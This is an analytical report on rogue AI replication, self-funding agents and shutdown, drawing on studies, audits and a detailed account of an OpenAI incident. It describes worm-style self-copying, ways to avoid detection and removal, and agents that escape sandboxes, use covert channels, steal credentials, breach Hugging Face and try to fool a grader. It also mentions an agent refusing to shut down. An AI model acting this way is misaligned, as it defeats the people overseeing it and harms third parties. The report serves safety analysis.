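| Model with 1 trillion parameters | 1 terabyte | 2.2 hours | 13 |
| Model with 5 trillion parameters | 5 terabytes | 11 hours | 63 |

Finding hardware to run the model is a bigger obstacle than transferring it. A connection ten times faster cuts the transfer from 2.2 hours to 13 minutes, and compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter halves both the time and the number of chips. The trillion-parameter model still needs a large server with many chips working together, and eight 80-gigabyte chips can't hold it uncompressed. Newer chips have more memory, so one large machine can be enough, but few organisations own one and most of those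 would notice a stranger using it. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, gave this as the reason that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos can't currently replicate itself.

Splitting a model across many small devices removes the need for a large server but makes the model extremely slow. Zhou and Freeman ran a 26-billion-parameter model on 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each. 华尔街见闻 reported a speed of 0.39 tokens per second. A token averages about three-quarters of an English word, so a thousand words would take nearly an hour. The researchers divided up the model and installed it on the boxes themselves.

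Several of the experts interviewed by Live Science pointed out that a large transfer can reveal what an agent is doing. Air and colleagues reply that AI companies routinely move files this large and that their agents used several different transfer methods. In some runs, instead of sending the weights, the agent had the target download Qwen from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models. Opus 4.6 did this most often, without any prompting. Someone monitoring traffic from the original server would then see no large file, but this method works only for models whose weights are already public.

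### Copying only the agent's instructions

An agent that uses a hosted model can copy itself without moving the weights. It copies its controller, instructions, memory and credentials to another computer, and the new copy sends its requests to the same model over the internet. The files transfer in a fraction of a second and run on almost any machine, so R is little more than the time needed to access one.

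Copies that rely on a company's hosted model are quick to make but can all stop at once. Pan and colleagues used open-weight models for this reason, explaining that if an agent built on an OpenAI model copied itself, both the original and the copy would stop when OpenAI shut down the model's server. This is much easier for a developer than finding every machine, as long as it can tell which requests come from the agent. Closing one account is enough if all the copies use it, but if they hold credentials for several accounts or can switch to another company's model, each account and model must be cut off separately. Guan and colleagues warn that a future worm could collect such credentials from the computers it enters.

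Their own worm combines the two methods. On a machine with a suitable graphics chip, it is designed to install a full copy of the model. On any other machine, it installs only the controller, which sends its requests to a copy of the model on a machine the worm already controls. Because no company hosts the model, none can cut off access to it.

The main experiment did not test the first of these methods. The researchers had only 30 graphics chips for all their simulated networks, so they ran the model on a shared pool, and every copy sent its requests there. The average of 20.4 machines therefore counts copies of the controller. The researchers acknowledge that the shared pool may have made the worm spread faster than it would have from a single captured chip. In a separate test with real chips attached, the worm installed and started the full model in 69% of 32 attempts.

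Disconnecting every machine that hosts the model would neutralise the worm, although Guan and colleagues say that disabling any subset of the infected machines would not. Only five of the 33 machines in the simulated network were meant to have graphics chips. If defenders disconnected those five, and the attacker's own machine if it also hosted the model, the controllers on the other 28 would have no model to do their reasoning. A worm on the open internet would have more places to put the model, but machines with large graphics chips would still be the first to look for.

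### Weak targets and explicit orders

According to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, offensive security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared many of Palisade's test environments to "soft jelly" and expected much less alarming results on a company network with even moderate monitoring. Air and colleagues concede that their test websites each had one easy flaw and no defensive software, and stored login details in places where real websites rarely keep them. They answer that hacking skills are improving separately, and that their main contribution is the replication that follows the break-in.

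That answer is fairly convincing about the trend but weak on the percentages. Opus 4 already broke into the target every time, so easy break-ins can't explain why Opus 4.6 did so much better. But the 81% success rate is for a barely defended machine, and stronger defences would lower it by an amount nobody has measured. Defences could also interfere with installation, for example by blocking downloads.

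Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, made a similar complaint about Anthropic's test. The target machines required no login, and the researchers' own software launched the AI programs. "The experiment was engineered to succeed," Kurtzer wrote in a post that Nolan quotes. The test indeed provides very little evidence about whether an agent can break into household devices. It provides better evidence about whether an agent can get a model running on a machine it has already entered. Zhou and Freeman had described their tests as simplified.

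The Toronto network was easy to attack in other ways. Every computer had at least one exploitable flaw and could reach every other, and none ran antivirus software or an active firewall. Guan and colleagues call the layout a worst case. They deliberately left out features for hiding the worm, and say an attacker could have the model devise ways to avoid detection. This is plausible, but they didn't test whether the worm could hide or get past defences. Their worm took about five days to reach half the network, which would give an alert security team time to respond.

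Air and colleagues are less optimistic about response times. They compare the 30 to 60 minutes that each replication takes with the median of 10 days that companies take to detect an intrusion, according to the security firm Mandiant. The comparison is fair for a company that doesn't know it has an intruder, but less relevant to an AI developer that is already watching its own agent and can cut it off within minutes.

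All of these experiments also told the agent to replicate or spread. That instruction matters a great deal if the worry is an agent that copies itself on its own initiative, but hardly at all if the worry is a criminal who launches a worm, because the criminal will give the same order. Palisade answers that its experiment measured whether models can replicate, not whether they tend to. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* also reports this answer.

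Other researchers have tried to measure models' tendency to copy themselves. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes one scenario in which an agent must keep an AI service's workload balanced, and another in which an automated process keeps shrinking the service to reclaim resources. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and colleagues in which more than half of the models tested tried to replicate under operational pressure of this kind. Those agents already had access to a cluster of computers, so they did not need to break into any. Anyone who later tries to switch the service off must find both copies, whatever the agent's reason for making the second one.

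The Anthropic and Toronto agents had to find their own targets, but only inside small test networks that the researchers had built. None of the experiments tested whether an agent could find a suitable machine on the open internet. Air and colleagues think finding one is probably the main bottleneck outside the laboratory, because few servers have suitable chips and the agent would need one that it could also break into. Palisade's public simulator assumes an unlimited supply of targets, so it gives only an upper limit on how fast copies could multiply. An agent with money, however, can rent a suitable server instead of breaking into one.

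## Agents that pay for and renew their own hosting

A rented server runs only as long as someone pays the rent. The replication experiments lasted hours or days, on machines the researchers supplied. To last for months on rented machines, an agent needs an income or a sponsor. If it has neither, nonpayment can stop it even if nobody has noticed it.

### The upkeep cycle

An agent might run its controller on a small rented server and use a model that belongs to an AI company. It needs money to pay both the hosting company and the AI company, and somewhere to keep that money. It also has to replace its access tokens before they expire and, if a provider closes its account, set up somewhere else with its memory intact. Failing at any of these can end the run, but a failure to earn money takes effect slowly because the agent can pay its bills from savings.

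Ordinary software has renewed hosting automatically for years, with cloud companies charging the card on file every month whether or not the cardholder remembers what the server is for. *Personality Self-Replicators*, a March 2026 essay about agents that spread by copying their text files, gives the example of a user who tells an agent to copy itself and goes to bed. The agent rents a second server with the user's login and starts the copy there. The copy earns no money and keeps running until someone notices the bill. The files that make the agent distinct total about 50 kilobytes, and some hosts offer small servers free, so the copy might cost only its model calls.

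An agent without a sponsor has to hold its own money. Banks require a legal identity, but a cryptocurrency wallet needs only a private key, and any program with the key can spend the balance. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency is so easy to exchange for goods and services that being able to acquire it is almost the same as being able to acquire resources. Some model services and cloud hosts already accept cryptocurrency. Under x402, a payment standard for software, a server responds to a request with a price, and the agent's program pays and repeats the request without opening an account.

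### Self-sovereign agents

*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-sovereign agent" for an agent that completes this cycle alone. The paper defines it as a persistent AI system that acts through digital interfaces to acquire and spend the resources it runs on, without continuing human involvement. Such an agent works without real-time oversight, has no fixed sponsor, can move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down, and changes its methods when conditions change. Three mechanisms would produce these properties: earning money, renting new machines to copy itself onto, and modifying its own strategies and code.

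Qu and colleagues arrange the path to self-sovereignty in four levels.

| Level | What the agent can do | What it takes to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carry out long tasks on a sponsor's accounts and money | End the program or revoke its credentials |
| 2 | Hold funds and cover its own costs | Shut down the one server or account it depends on, whatever its balance |
| 3 | Rent new servers and move its keys and memory to them | Remove copies faster than new ones appear |
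| 4 | Rewrite its own strategies, tools and code as well | Remove copies that adapt to each countermeasure |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry.

An agent that supports itself has to pay for running the model, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and failed attempts. Failed attempts can cost far more than the rest. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test on real freelance projects, in which a leading agent completed 2.5% of the jobs to a professional standard. At that rate, an agent pays for an average of 40 attempts per finished job. If each attempt costs $2 (an invented figure), the agent has to earn an average of at least $80 per finished job to cover them.

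Qu and colleagues argue that self-sovereign agents are a near-term possibility because each part already exists: wallets, cloud services that software can rent, and agents that do paid work. The skill tests are a reason for caution, since models in those tests passed every step of a task separately but failed the whole task. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agents exist yet, and that most wallet-holding agents so far, such as the chatbot Truth Terminal, have relied on a single source of income, typically issuing novelty "meme" coins.

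Qu and colleagues also emphasize that nobody can disable a cryptographic wallet at the protocol level. That is true of the key, but hosting companies can refuse to take the agent's money, and the companies behind some dollar-linked tokens can freeze a balance. They suggest freezing or seizing an agent's funds as a legal remedy, which assumes that some such intermediary exists.

### OpenLife's twelve weeks

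*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to a field test of the whole cycle. In spring 2026, the Japan-based team put six agents on the open internet with a budget and no assigned task. Two ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, two on Gemini 3.1 Pro, one on GPT-5.4 and one on a small open-weight model. A scheduler woke each agent at intervals. Each model call used up some of the agent's budget, and an agent with none left counted as dead. The researchers built the system on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent framework. Its standard prompt included an instruction not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. The researchers removed that instruction in late April, and the agents' unprompted activity then rose steeply, although other changes to the system may have contributed.

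The agents started with a fixed balance of $600 and were meant to run until they had spent it. None earned enough to carry on. From 9 May the researchers kept them going with an allowance of $15 a day. The first outside income came in mid-June, on about the 85th day, when an agent called sami sold a stranger a short book of its own essays for $5, enough to run for eight hours at $15 a day.

Savings are a form of reserve. With a balance M, daily costs C and a daily income R that is smaller than C, the agent lasts

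B = M / (C − R) days.

An agent with $600 that spends $15 a day and earns nothing runs for 40 days after its sponsor stops funding it. Withdrawing an agent's allowance is therefore one of the slowest ways to shut it down, and the agent can delay the shutdown further by waking less often. Early in the OpenLife run, one agent woke every five minutes through the night at a few cents a time, and spent most of its daily budget on waking up and going back to sleep. The researchers lengthened the interval and later let the agents set it themselves. If each wake-up costs 3 cents, an agent on a free server that wakes once a day can run for 500 days on $15.

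Besides paying, people created the accounts, repaired failures and made the software changes that the agents requested. Masumori and colleagues say that an agent cannot obtain an identity or a wallet on its own, and they list phone verification, CAPTCHAs and unreliable logins among the obstacles. The agents handled credentials badly in at least one case, when an agent called liv accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. An agent that has lost a credential could replace it with a stranger's key, but offering such a key is also an easy way to trap the agent.

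The agents' migration to other machines remained mostly a plan. They devised an "Escape Pod" protocol, under which the group must agree that a member's host machine has failed before an encrypted copy of that member may move elsewhere. Masumori and colleagues describe the design but no case of its use.

The experiment probably understates what a determined developer could get out of the same models. Nobody gave the agents a business to run, and the researchers found them much better at solving problems people gave them than at finding the problems they had to solve to keep themselves running. Stronger models have also come out since.

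### What AI-run businesses have earned

Andon Labs, a startup that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses for profit, has had a Gemini-powered agent called Mona running a café in Stockholm since mid-April 2026 on a budget of $21,000. By 12 May the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, according to Associated Press figures cited by Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. The spending included setup costs, 3,000 rubber gloves and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. Andon Labs attributed the glove and tomato purchases to old orders dropping out of the text the model could see.

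Three days later, PYMNTS covered the same café under a very different headline, *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Any boom had ended by November. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café was then making fewer than ten sales on most days. On many of those days, running the model cost at least as much as the café took in, so the café failed the level 2 condition even before counting coffee, wages and rent.

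The company's San Francisco shop has had similar results. Its owners gave an agent called Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna forecast a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. By September, the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) described the shop as "losing money fast".

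Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, is much happier with the vending machine that the company installed at Anthropic's office. He said at a *Fortune* conference that he doubted humans could do much better, but the article covering his remarks, *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), includes no accounts to back this up.

These businesses are better evidence of how agents handle administration than of how they earn income. Mona arranged the café's electricity and internet, got permits for outdoor seating and opened accounts with wholesalers. The identity checks that defeated every model in RepliBench were evidently no great obstacle to an agent backed by a registered company. That backing also gives people an easy off-switch, since Andon Labs signed the café's lease and formally employs the shop's staff. Lichtenberg reports that during a demonstration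 for *Fortune*, a journalist told one of the company's agents to terminate itself and hand control to a human, and it refused. The agent had turned down several other requests from the same newsroom, and may simply have been ignoring a customer with no authority over it.

Trading seems a more natural way for software to earn money, and the records are larger. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) covers 3,505 accounts in which agents traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days. Only 16.2% of the accounts finished in profit, and the median account returned about half of what its owner put in. Each trade carried a 2.3% fee, which would make most active traders lose money. A second fleet of agents from the same laboratory paid far lower fees and traded mostly with simulated money at live prices, but it lost money even with fees set to zero.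 In one week of August 2026, 15% of its active agents were in profit, compared with 53% of comparable human accounts.

An agent that lived by trading would also have to pay for the computation behind its decisions. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, estimates the annual bill as trading days × decisions per day × cost per decision. The accounts in the first fleet averaged about 100 decisions a day. At a hypothetical price of one cent per decision, trading every day would cost $365 a year. That would be negligible for a large account, but a $500 account could almost never earn enough to cover it.

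The most encouraging results come from simulation. In Vending-Bench 2, also by Andon Labs, an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year, dealing with dishonest suppliers and customers who want refunds. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, a summary of the benchmark, a run produces 60 to 100 million tokens of output, and the simulation charges the agent $100 per million. The agent must therefore earn $6,000 to $10,000 to cover its model costs before it makes a profit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still finished with an average of $7,204, the best of the early-2026 models listed. Andon Labs estimates on Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000. These results show that a model can cover its own costs for a simulated year, in a business that someone else set up and that has a supply of customers.

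### Illustration 3: rent against income

*InferenceBench* (2026), a test of how well agents speed up AI models, uses the rental company Runpod's listed price of $1.99 an hour for an 80-gigabyte H100 chip. If that price is rounded to $2, a machine with eight chips costs $384 a day (8 chips × $2 × 24 hours), or about $140,000 a year. The next table compares this with other costs and incomes, converted to daily figures.

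| Cost or income | Dollars a day |
|---|---|
| *Cost:* OpenLife's allowance, using mostly hosted models | 15 |
| *Cost:* two rented chips, enough to hold Qwen3.5-122B | 96 |
| *Cost:* eight rented chips | 384 |
| *Income:* sami's book, averaged over twelve weeks | 0.06 |
| *Income:* Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Vending-Bench 2, after model costs (simulated) | 20 |
| *Income:* a blog-writing agent, as its developer reported it | 29 |
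| *Income:* strong human strategy in Vending-Bench 2 (simulated) | 173 |
| *Income:* Mona's first four weeks of sales, before any costs | about 200 |

None of these incomes would pay for the eight chips. The blog figure comes from a developer's social media post, cited by Qu and colleagues, about an agent that published more than 2,000 posts and took in roughly $200 in a week. The developer claimed this revenue without giving costs. If accurate, it would cover twice OpenLife's allowance but less than a third of the rent on two chips.

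Hosted models can be even cheaper for an agent that does little. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulated economy of six AI-run coffee firms, simulating 90 days costs $124 in model fees for all six, or about 23 cents per firm per simulated day. An agent can therefore most easily afford to keep running if it rents a tiny server and calls a company's model, but the company can cut it off. To avoid depending on that company, the agent would have to rent enough chips to run a model itself, and no agent in these records has come close to earning enough for that.

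A large server can handle requests from many agents at once, so agents can share its cost. Forty agents splitting the eight chips would pay $9.60 each, but they would all stop if the server did.

### METR's case for growth at scale

In a 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR examined what would limit the number of AI agents already operating outside human control with their own copy of a model's weights. It found no decisive barrier to growth at large scale. Such agents could fund themselves through crime, for example by posing as a supplier in emails that ask a company to pay an invoice. They could get chips through ordinary sellers and intermediaries, and spread across many small hidden sites that the authorities would struggle to find. METR called the conclusions tentative and was not prioritizing the scenario in its own work.

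The premise about income is hard to test because all the poor earnings described above come from legal or nearly legal work, and no laboratory can let an agent defraud real companies to see how much it makes. Qu and colleagues think that an agent optimising for revenue might drift into crime because crime pays better, and that training it to respect the law reduces this risk without removing it. But human criminals have the same models, as well as bank accounts, passports and friends, so they would have an advantage in competing for the same victims. The size of the market for fraud is therefore a poor guide to how much of it would go to agents working alone.

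Access to chips is the easier premise to accept on a small scale, because prices are public, anyone with a payment card can rent chips, and a person can lend an agent the identity it lacks. The premise looks weaker on a large scale. Renting eight-chip machines would cost over $380,000 a day for every thousand, and agents running on thousands of them would struggle to move that much money without a bank or tax office noticing. If the agents bought hardware instead, they would need a person to unpack it and plug it in.

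*Personality Self-Replicators* describes four ways people could try to stop an agent that is evading takedown. A hosting company can shut down the agent's server. A model provider can block its requests, though the agent may switch to another provider or an open-weight model. Card companies can stop its payments, but cryptocurrency payments are harder to stop. Security researchers can look for flaws in the agent framework, since software that agents write in a hurry tends to have many. The essay rates the difficulty of shutdown as anything from simple to very difficult. Each of these parties sees only its own part of the agent's activity. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that no party has the authority to enforce a shutdown across all of them, and places rogue replication at the edge of what the organisations deploying agents can control.

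A sceptic can answer that loose agents would have to keep evading people who were trying to remove them, with far less computing power than the AI companies have, and that the companies' newer models would be helping with the search. This is a strong objection to the idea that such agents would take over the economy, but a weaker one to the idea that some of them would survive. Qu and colleagues draw the same distinction when they write that "centralized control affects prevalence, not existence".

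In a 2026 assessment of agents inside AI companies, quoted in Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery*, METR judged that a rogue deployment by the agents of February and March would not have withstood a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. This does not change the 2024 conclusion, because a company can shut down its own machines and the earlier analysis concerned machines owned by others.

### Illustration 4: copies made and copies removed

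Qu and colleagues' level 3 condition, that copies appear faster than people remove them, can be turned into a forecast. Let each copy make b new copies a day on average, and let people remove a fraction d of the copies each day. Starting from N₀ copies, the number after t days is

N(t) = N₀ e^((b − d)t).

If b = 0.10, each agent makes one new copy every ten days. Palisade's agents copied themselves in about an hour on prepared targets, so most of those ten days would be spent finding the money or the machine. If people find and remove one copy in twenty each day (d = 0.05), the number of copies doubles every ln 2 / (0.10 − 0.05) ≈ 14 days, and 100 copies become about 9,000 in three months. If people remove three in twenty each day (d = 0.15), the number halves every 14 days, and 100 copies fall to about one in three months.

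To grow at this rate, each copy must also earn enough to pay for new ones. Suppose each new copy costs a week's upkeep before it earns anything. With eight rented chips at $384 a day, that week costs $2,688, so a copy that makes 0.10 new copies a day must earn $384 + $269 = $653 a day. With a hosted model at $15 a day, it needs only $25.50 a day. The blog-writing agent's reported income would just about cover that, but a thousand copies of it would compete for the same readers, so b would fall as the population grew.

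The formula treats removals as steady and separate, so it doesn't cover copies that all depend on one developer's hosted model.

Chance also matters while there are few copies. If copies are made and removed at random at these rates, and b is larger than d, the descendants of a single copy eventually die out with probability d/b. With b = 0.10 and d = 0.05, that probability is one half for a single copy and 0.5^10, or about 1 in 1,000, for ten. Removing the first few copies quickly is therefore far more effective than the same effort a month later, when there are too many copies for them to be likely to die out by chance.

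Stopping too soon is a mistake for the same reason. With d = 0.15, a thousand copies take 138 days to fall to about one. If the authorities stop after 60 days, 50 copies remain, and with d back at 0.05 they grow to a thousand again in two months. Recovery could be faster in practice, because the surviving copies would tend to be the ones that were hardest to find. *Personality Self-Replicators* cites Emotet, malware that had no AI model to help it adapt. In 2021 police from eight countries seized its servers and made arrests, and within a year it was spreading again.

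## What audits and a real incident show about stopping agents inside AI companies

Agents on rented servers are hard to stop partly because nobody controls every machine and account they use. An AI company, by contrast, controls nearly everything its internal agents depend on, since it runs the servers, holds the weights, issues most of the credentials and pays the bills. If it ends an agent's run without warning, the agent has no reserve, so W + B is close to zero and the shutdown should work. But the company has to notice that an agent needs stopping and find everything the agent has set up.

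### METR's audit of four AI companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between 16 February and 16 March 2026. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their full written reasoning (chain of thought). Each also gave METR unpublished information about how it used and monitored its agents.

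METR investigated whether these agents could start a rogue deployment, which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It grouped the evidence under means, motive and opportunity, and its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

- **Means** are the harmful actions the agents were capable of. When progress was cheap to check, agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.
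- **Motive** is whether they might attempt such actions. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
- **Opportunity** is whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards. The most advanced models still had to reason in ordinary language on hard tasks, so monitoring that reasoning was likely to work. The companies' monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though their quality varied.

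METR concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

The shutdown finding fits the evidence on means, because agents would have to hide from the company and predict its next move to outlast a search, and METR found them weak at both. However, METR lists no drill in which a company tried to shut agents down among its evidence, so the finding is an informed prediction. It also applies only to a high-priority effort, which a company won't make until it recognises a serious problem.

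The companies had some influence over what METR published. Until it approved the use of its private information, any company could have left the pilot without public notice, and each could redact that information. METR also left out some unflattering claims it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. But the companies did not have the right to approve the public report, and METR stands by its conclusions.

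METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the audit in late 2026. No second report appears to have come out by early December, so the audit describes models about nine months old. More recent evidence comes from an incident in which OpenAI had to stop its own agents.

### An evaluation that reached another company

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. The agents worked in sandboxes with no direct internet access and were not supposed to communicate with one another, but they could all install software from the same internal package server. Some of them found ways to exchange messages and reach the internet through this server. They then collected credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to break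 into Hugging Face's production systems.

OpenAI's technical report, published in August, attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and a smaller part to GPT-5.6 Sol. Both were running without some of the safeguards that OpenAI applies to its public products. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Meta later disclosed that their models had also broken into real systems during tests.

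| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff advise that the evaluation need not stop |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds the package server and revokes the agents' credentials |
| 7–8 July | Evaluations resume; agents regain internet access and set up new message boards |
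| 9–13 July | Agents probe and then break into Hugging Face, which cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who is behind it |
| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about unusual credential activity on its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Staff begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Staff remove 22 administrator accounts created by agents, disable 311 repositories used for messages, and link the activity to Hugging Face |
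| 21 July | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| 23 July | Staff report that all workloads using the research model's family have shut down |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the main research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | Staff find and stop one more model from the same family |

*Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (noze, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded the first action at 02:28 on 9 July and the last at 14:14 on 13 July, but OpenAI dates the compromise of production systems to 11–13 July. 9 July is the better starting point for measuring how long the agents went unnoticed.

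### How long OpenAI took to notice

| Delay | Length |
|---|---|
| Agents regain internet access → OpenAI's alert | 11.5 days |
| First action against Hugging Face → OpenAI's alert | 10.4 days |
| Hugging Face's disclosure → OpenAI makes the connection | About 4 days |
| OpenAI's alert → staff begin stopping runs | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| OpenAI's alert → model family reported shut down | About 4 days |
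| OpenAI's alert → last model found and stopped | About 10 days |

The 10.4 days are close to Mandiant's 10-day median for detecting an intruder. OpenAI should have done far better, because these were its own agents and it could record their reasoning. In July that advantage helped very little, because nobody at the company knew there was anything to cut off.

The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored with another company. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the intrusion, which suggested that both companies were investigating the same agents. If the agents had not acted on OpenAI's systems, OpenAI might have taken even longer to discover the break-in.

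Hugging Face noticed much sooner. It cut off the agents about four and a half days after their first action, and about 46 hours after they first ran commands on its servers. It also replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines. But it couldn't switch off the agents because it didn't know whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) leaves open whether the attacker was using a hosted model or an open-weight one. The day after that disclosure, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached OpenAI's data. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI then discovered it was the culprit.

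OpenAI had missed earlier chances to stop the agents. The most striking was on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Responders traced that day's alert to an ExploitGym evaluation and found that its agents were using the package server as a message board and as a route into other parts of the network. The on-call staff could have stopped the run but advised that this was unnecessary. A week later, heavy agent activity knocked the server offline. The leaders handling that outage did not understand the significance of the message board, which another team had seen in May.

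These missed chances support the reading in the title of IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026). OpenAI partly agrees, writing that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". OpenAI had an off-switch throughout, and using it would have meant losing one evaluation run. Staff had to decide whether the agents' behaviour was serious enough to justify that loss, and they judged it wrongly.

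OpenAI says the chain-of-thought monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. But OpenAI used lessons from this incident to help its monitoring tools better recognise this kind of behaviour, so detecting the same incident is an easy test. An alert is also not enough if the person who receives it lets the run continue, as happened on 27 June.

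### How long the shutdown took

After the alert on 19 July, OpenAI's staff needed more than five hours to trace the activity and begin stopping the runs. In that time, agents read 956 stored credentials from OpenAI's cloud systems, took control of the machine running their environment and created an administrator account. Staff deleted the account at 00:55 the next morning, more than seven hours after they began stopping the runs.

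On 20 July they blocked ExploitGym from starting and removed the package server from the research environment. They also initially denied the research sandboxes all outbound network access. The network block was probably their most useful step, because it would have made it much harder for any misbehaving program they had missed to reach another machine.

Completing the shutdown took much longer. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the research model's family was shut down, and OpenAI had locked away the weights. Yet OpenAI also says it stopped all training and use of the main model on 25 July, which is odd if everything had already stopped by the 23rd. Staff may have missed some workloads in the first count, or the later date may mark a formal order. On 29 July, staff found another checkpoint, a saved version of a model from the same family, still running with little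 traffic. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that this checkpoint was hiding or had taken part in the attack. Most likely, OpenAI did not have a complete list of what it was running.

METR's prediction from the spring was therefore correct in that the agents did not withstand a high-priority effort to shut them down. But this was an easy test, because OpenAI's timeline records no attempt by the agents to resist. An agent trying to outlast the shutdown could have used those extra days, especially if it was running on a model that nobody had listed.

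OpenAI's account mentions no theft of weights, so the models doing the agents' reasoning were still on its own systems. This was another advantage, which OpenAI would lose if a model copied itself elsewhere. The agents had installed a small program on Hugging Face's servers that checked every few seconds for new commands but couldn't generate its own. Once OpenAI stopped the models, such programs received no new commands unless some other person or agent took them over.

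### What outlived the agents

At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the message board stopped at the same time. By early that day, all eleven agents that METR's analysis identified as the attack's most important coordinators had stopped. METR doesn't know why, but suspects that some outside process killed them. Activity on the board fell sharply, but the attack continued for another day and a half. The remaining agents could still use the credentials, tools and instructions that the others had posted.

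The agents had been handing work on in this way from the start. A newer agent with the same task and a much larger budget soon contacted the agent that had set up the main message board. The older agent passed on its notes, and the newer one then directed hundreds of others. None of these agents had to keep running for the project to continue.

Later agents also used credentials left over from an earlier run. The package server identified administrators by digitally signed passes, and it accepted any pass with a valid signature. On 13 July, agents obtained the key used to sign these passes. Six days later, agents in a separate run, using a different model, found leftover key material and the code for using it in storage that they could read. They issued themselves new administrator passes, which again gave agents control of the server.

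Nothing had to keep running during those six days, because a stolen key needs no electricity and stays valid until someone revokes it. The agents didn't have to find new machines either, since OpenAI provided machines for every new batch of evaluations. Losing a machine was therefore only a temporary problem for them, whereas a working administrator credential was hard to get and useful to every later agent.

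A complete shutdown therefore has to cover more than the agents' accounts. Removing the 22 administrator accounts would have achieved little if agents could still sign passes for new ones. OpenAI also had to deal with the keys, the message repositories and any tools the agents had left behind, and it began rebuilding the compromised cluster, its database and its storage. Files the agents had stored with an outside company needed a separate clean-up, and Hugging Face had to ask the cloud company Modal to lock the agents out of a customer's environment.

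The clean-up on 5 and 6 July had removed the shared credential and, as a side effect, erased the message board. The rebuilt server came online at 01:16 on 6 July, and by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet through it again. They had therefore replaced their lost internet access in less than 47 hours, and probably much less, since evaluations had resumed only on 7 July.

The agents relearned so quickly partly because the research model was being trained while the earlier message boards existed. OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents for using improvised channels and for probing the systems around them. Rebuilding the server deleted the old messages but left these habits in the model's weights. A company that stops every agent and replaces every credential can therefore bring the problem back by restarting the same model. OpenAI eventually encrypted the research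 model and barred its own researchers from using it.

### What the agents were trying to achieve

OpenAI (2026) first explained the attack as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. METR's investigators found from the agents' reasoning that most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool the automated grader. Many agents had been given tasks that were impossible to solve in the intended way. They had worked out another way to generate the correct answers, but believed the grader would also check how they had obtained them.

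OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. OpenAI notes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents could have submitted the answers they already had, and that the attack did not improve their scores.

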